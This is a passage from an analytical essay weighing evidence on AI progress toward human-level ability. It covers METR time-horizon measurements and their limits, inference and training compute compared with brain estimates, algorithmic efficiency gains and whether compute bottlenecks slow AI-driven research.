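METR's time horizons compare AI systems with experts, rating a task's difficulty by how long an expert needs to do it, not by how long the system works. The best public models had a 50% time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues had measured time horizons of up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers, and models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

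The scale has flaws, but they are too small to account for this progress. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, though a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the early part of the trend less impressive, but the gains since March 2025 all lie beyond that easier range.

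A larger doubt is whether progress will extend to tasks whose results are hard to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Developers can then use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results. Success is harder to reward when nobody can define it or when it takes months to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports two of METR's tests of judgement. METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations designed by models useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

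AI companies' internal data also give shorter horizons. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons for the same models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply internal horizons of about twelve minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours on their own. Their 50% horizon on such tasks is therefore probably a few hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Udinmwen also reports that the agents fail at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models.

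The two sets of figures are compatible because METR gives models self-contained tasks with clear goals, while a company's tasks depend on a large body of existing code and on colleagues' unwritten knowledge. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so models would close it in about a year and a half at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown more slowly than the forecasts, so it is uncertain how long messy work will delay human-level performance.

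Small error rates also matter in long tasks. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result, it completes a thirty-step task only about 40% of the time. Models can often notice and fix their mistakes, so they do better than this, but occasional errors are one likely reason they still fail at long projects.

By Chalmers's definition, AI systems are well past the average human in programming and mathematics but still fall short of people in some kinds of judgement. If human-level ability means matching people at every mental task, premise 3 has not yet come true. Still, time horizons rose from about an hour to as much as 27 hours in twenty months, which counts against Walsh's possibility that gains shrink to nothing.

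### The computing power that AI systems use

The computing power these abilities take depends partly on the size of the model. Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, but some developers release theirs as open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. One example is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. According to its technical report, it has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. It uses only 37 billion of them, its active parameters, to process each token, a piece of text that is on average a little shorter than a word.

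Each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so

FLOP/s ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens per second

DeepSeek-V3 needs about 3.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s to generate 50 tokens a second, which is much faster than anyone speaks. The best models of 2026 may be considerably larger. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) guesses that some of the Claude Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters.

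| Model at 50 tokens a second | FLOP/s | Times below 10^15 | Times below 10^18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 37 billion active parameters | 3.7 × 10^12 | 270 | 270,000 |
| Hypothetical model, 450 billion active parameters | 4.5 × 10^13 | 22 | 22,000 |

Both results are below Moravec's estimate of 10^14 and far below the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith considers more likely than not to be enough for the brain's tasks. They are further still below 10^18, the level 4 figure for emulation. This suggests that hardware is no longer the main obstacle to running a capable AI system. A modern AI chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, although a model of this size needs several chips to fit in memory.

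The rate of 50 tokens a second is arbitrary, because nobody knows how many tokens correspond to a second of human thought. Comparing whole tasks avoids this problem. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 2.9 × 10^19 operations in an eight-hour working day. With the same number of operations, DeepSeek-V3 could process about 390 million tokens, and the larger hypothetical model about 32 million. An agent that finished a day's work with fewer tokens than that would have used fewer operations than a brain doing the same work.

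The comparison cannot show that a human-level mind would run on 10^13 FLOP/s, because none of these models has all of a person's abilities. While a person writes, the brain also sees, controls a body and changes its own connections. A language model's parameters stay fixed while it works, so it can use the text in its context but does not learn from the job as a person does. The comparison also does not show that the brain estimates are too high. The brain may use the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second for work that another design could do with far fewer, just as a pocket calculator multiplies with far less hardware than a person needs.

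Training takes much more computing power. A common rule of thumb is 6 FLOP per active parameter per training token. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by this rule took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about three times the 10^24 operations that a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs during a person's upbringing, though this comparison leaves out the human effort behind the training text.

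The newest models have not gone as far beyond this as many observers assumed. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. backslashN notes that this figure includes later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning. The largest models may well have used more.

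At 10^15 FLOP/s, 10^26 operations are equivalent to a hundred upbringings. A developer who trains for four months, or 10^7 seconds, needs 10^19 FLOP/s, and somewhat more in practice because training seldom runs at a machine's peak speed. Colossus 2, at about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s, is 150 times as fast and could in principle finish the computation in less than a day. For systems like these, training rather than running determines the requirement H, and the largest machines easily exceed it.

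### How better algorithms lower the requirement

The computing power required, H, depends on the methods people know, and better methods lower it. The argument from sufficient acceleration treats H as fixed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and draws on the company's own training records.

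Some of his evidence concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. In figures that 凤凰网 reproduces, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had practically the same pretraining loss, 0.904, and o3's was barely lower at 0.902. Yet they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Three successive Claude Sonnet models rose from 130 to 140.5 on the index with almost identical losses.

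Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning after pretraining, which also uses computing power, so the gains did not come from ideas alone. But they show that the same underlying model can become far more capable when its developers find a better way to train it, as one would expect if software had been limiting AI's abilities.

Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a capability that took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train one year would take about 10^25 the next. From 2019 to 2025, the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year, as spending rose 1.9-fold a year and performance per dollar 1.3-fold. Together, these trends would increase a leading developer's effective computing power about fifteenfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, better algorithms contribute about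 two thirds of this growth, higher spending a quarter and cheaper computing a tenth.

These shares are rough because the hardware figures describe the largest machines, not the computing power developers used to train particular models, and because the three trends affect one another. But the estimate agrees with Kaplan's judgement, and the share it gives to the falling price of computing, on which Moravec, Kurzweil and Bostrom based their forecasts, is surprisingly small.

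A falling requirement also means that computing power could pass human level after hardware has stopped improving. Suppose that computing power is stuck at its ceiling K, and that the requirement starts at H₀ and falls by a factor g each year. The requirement drops below the ceiling after

years = log(H₀/K) / log(g)

If the hardware is a thousand times too slow and g is 6, closing the gap takes just under four years. If it is a million times too slow, closing the gap takes less than eight.

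Algorithms cannot improve forever, since any task needs some minimum amount of computation. Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. His example is Moore's law. The industry sustained it from 1971 to 2014 only by spending vastly more on research, while the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold. If algorithmic progress slowed in the same way, the requirement might stop falling before it reached K.

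Suppose that efficiency improves sixfold in the first year, and that the yearly gain, measured in factors of ten, then shrinks by a fifth each year. The total improvement would approach a limit of about 7,800-fold. Hardware a thousand times too slow would still become sufficient after nearly seven years, instead of the four it would take if efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, but hardware a million times too slow never would. Premise 2 can therefore still hold with the help of algorithmic progress if computing power levels off somewhat below the original requirement, but not if it levels off extremely far below it.

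The falling requirement also helps explain the complaint that software lags behind hardware. Lacking the right software means, in practice, needing much more computing power. On the trend of 2.5-fold growth a year, the fastest AI machine passed 10^19 FLOP/s by about 2020, enough to perform 10^26 operations in four months. But nobody could have trained a 2026 model on it then. If algorithms improved sixfold a year from 2020 to 2026, the methods of 2020 would have needed nearly 50,000 times as many operations as those of 2026. Researchers have been lowering the requirement while engineers have raised the computing power available.

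The reduction applies mainly to machines that do what the brain does using different methods. An emulator has less freedom to substitute methods because it must reproduce the behaviour of the brain's parts.

### Why research still needs computing power

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by trying many ideas, most of which fail, and each trial requires training a model. They also use computing power to generate training data and run reinforcement learning.

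Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If an H100 chip costs $2 an hour to rent and runs at 40% of its peak speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending. Much of the rest goes to serving customers, but enough is left for a great many experiments.

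A shortage of computing power would slow the research more if more of the work consists of waiting for experiments. Thorstad cites the general rule that if a tenth of a process cannot be sped up, the whole can become at most ten times as fast. If experiments took up half of the research time, even infinitely fast researchers could only double the pace.

Recent evidence suggests that the limit is not yet holding progress back much. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes METR's examination of internal data at Anthropic. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems doing research. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot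 check this finding.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power holds research back, though a shortage could still start to do so later. Anthropic's computing power was also growing rapidly at the time, so the doubling is weaker evidence about what would happen if that growth stalled.

Davidson also raises the possibility that much algorithmic progress depends on scale. Some methods may work only on very large models, so researchers with small machines would never discover them or would discard them as useless. In that case, part of what looks like algorithmic progress is really a delayed benefit of larger machines, and the estimate that algorithms contribute two thirds of the growth understates hardware's contribution. A ceiling on computing power would then also slow the fall in the computing power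 required, and the estimate of four years to close a thousandfold gap would be too optimistic.
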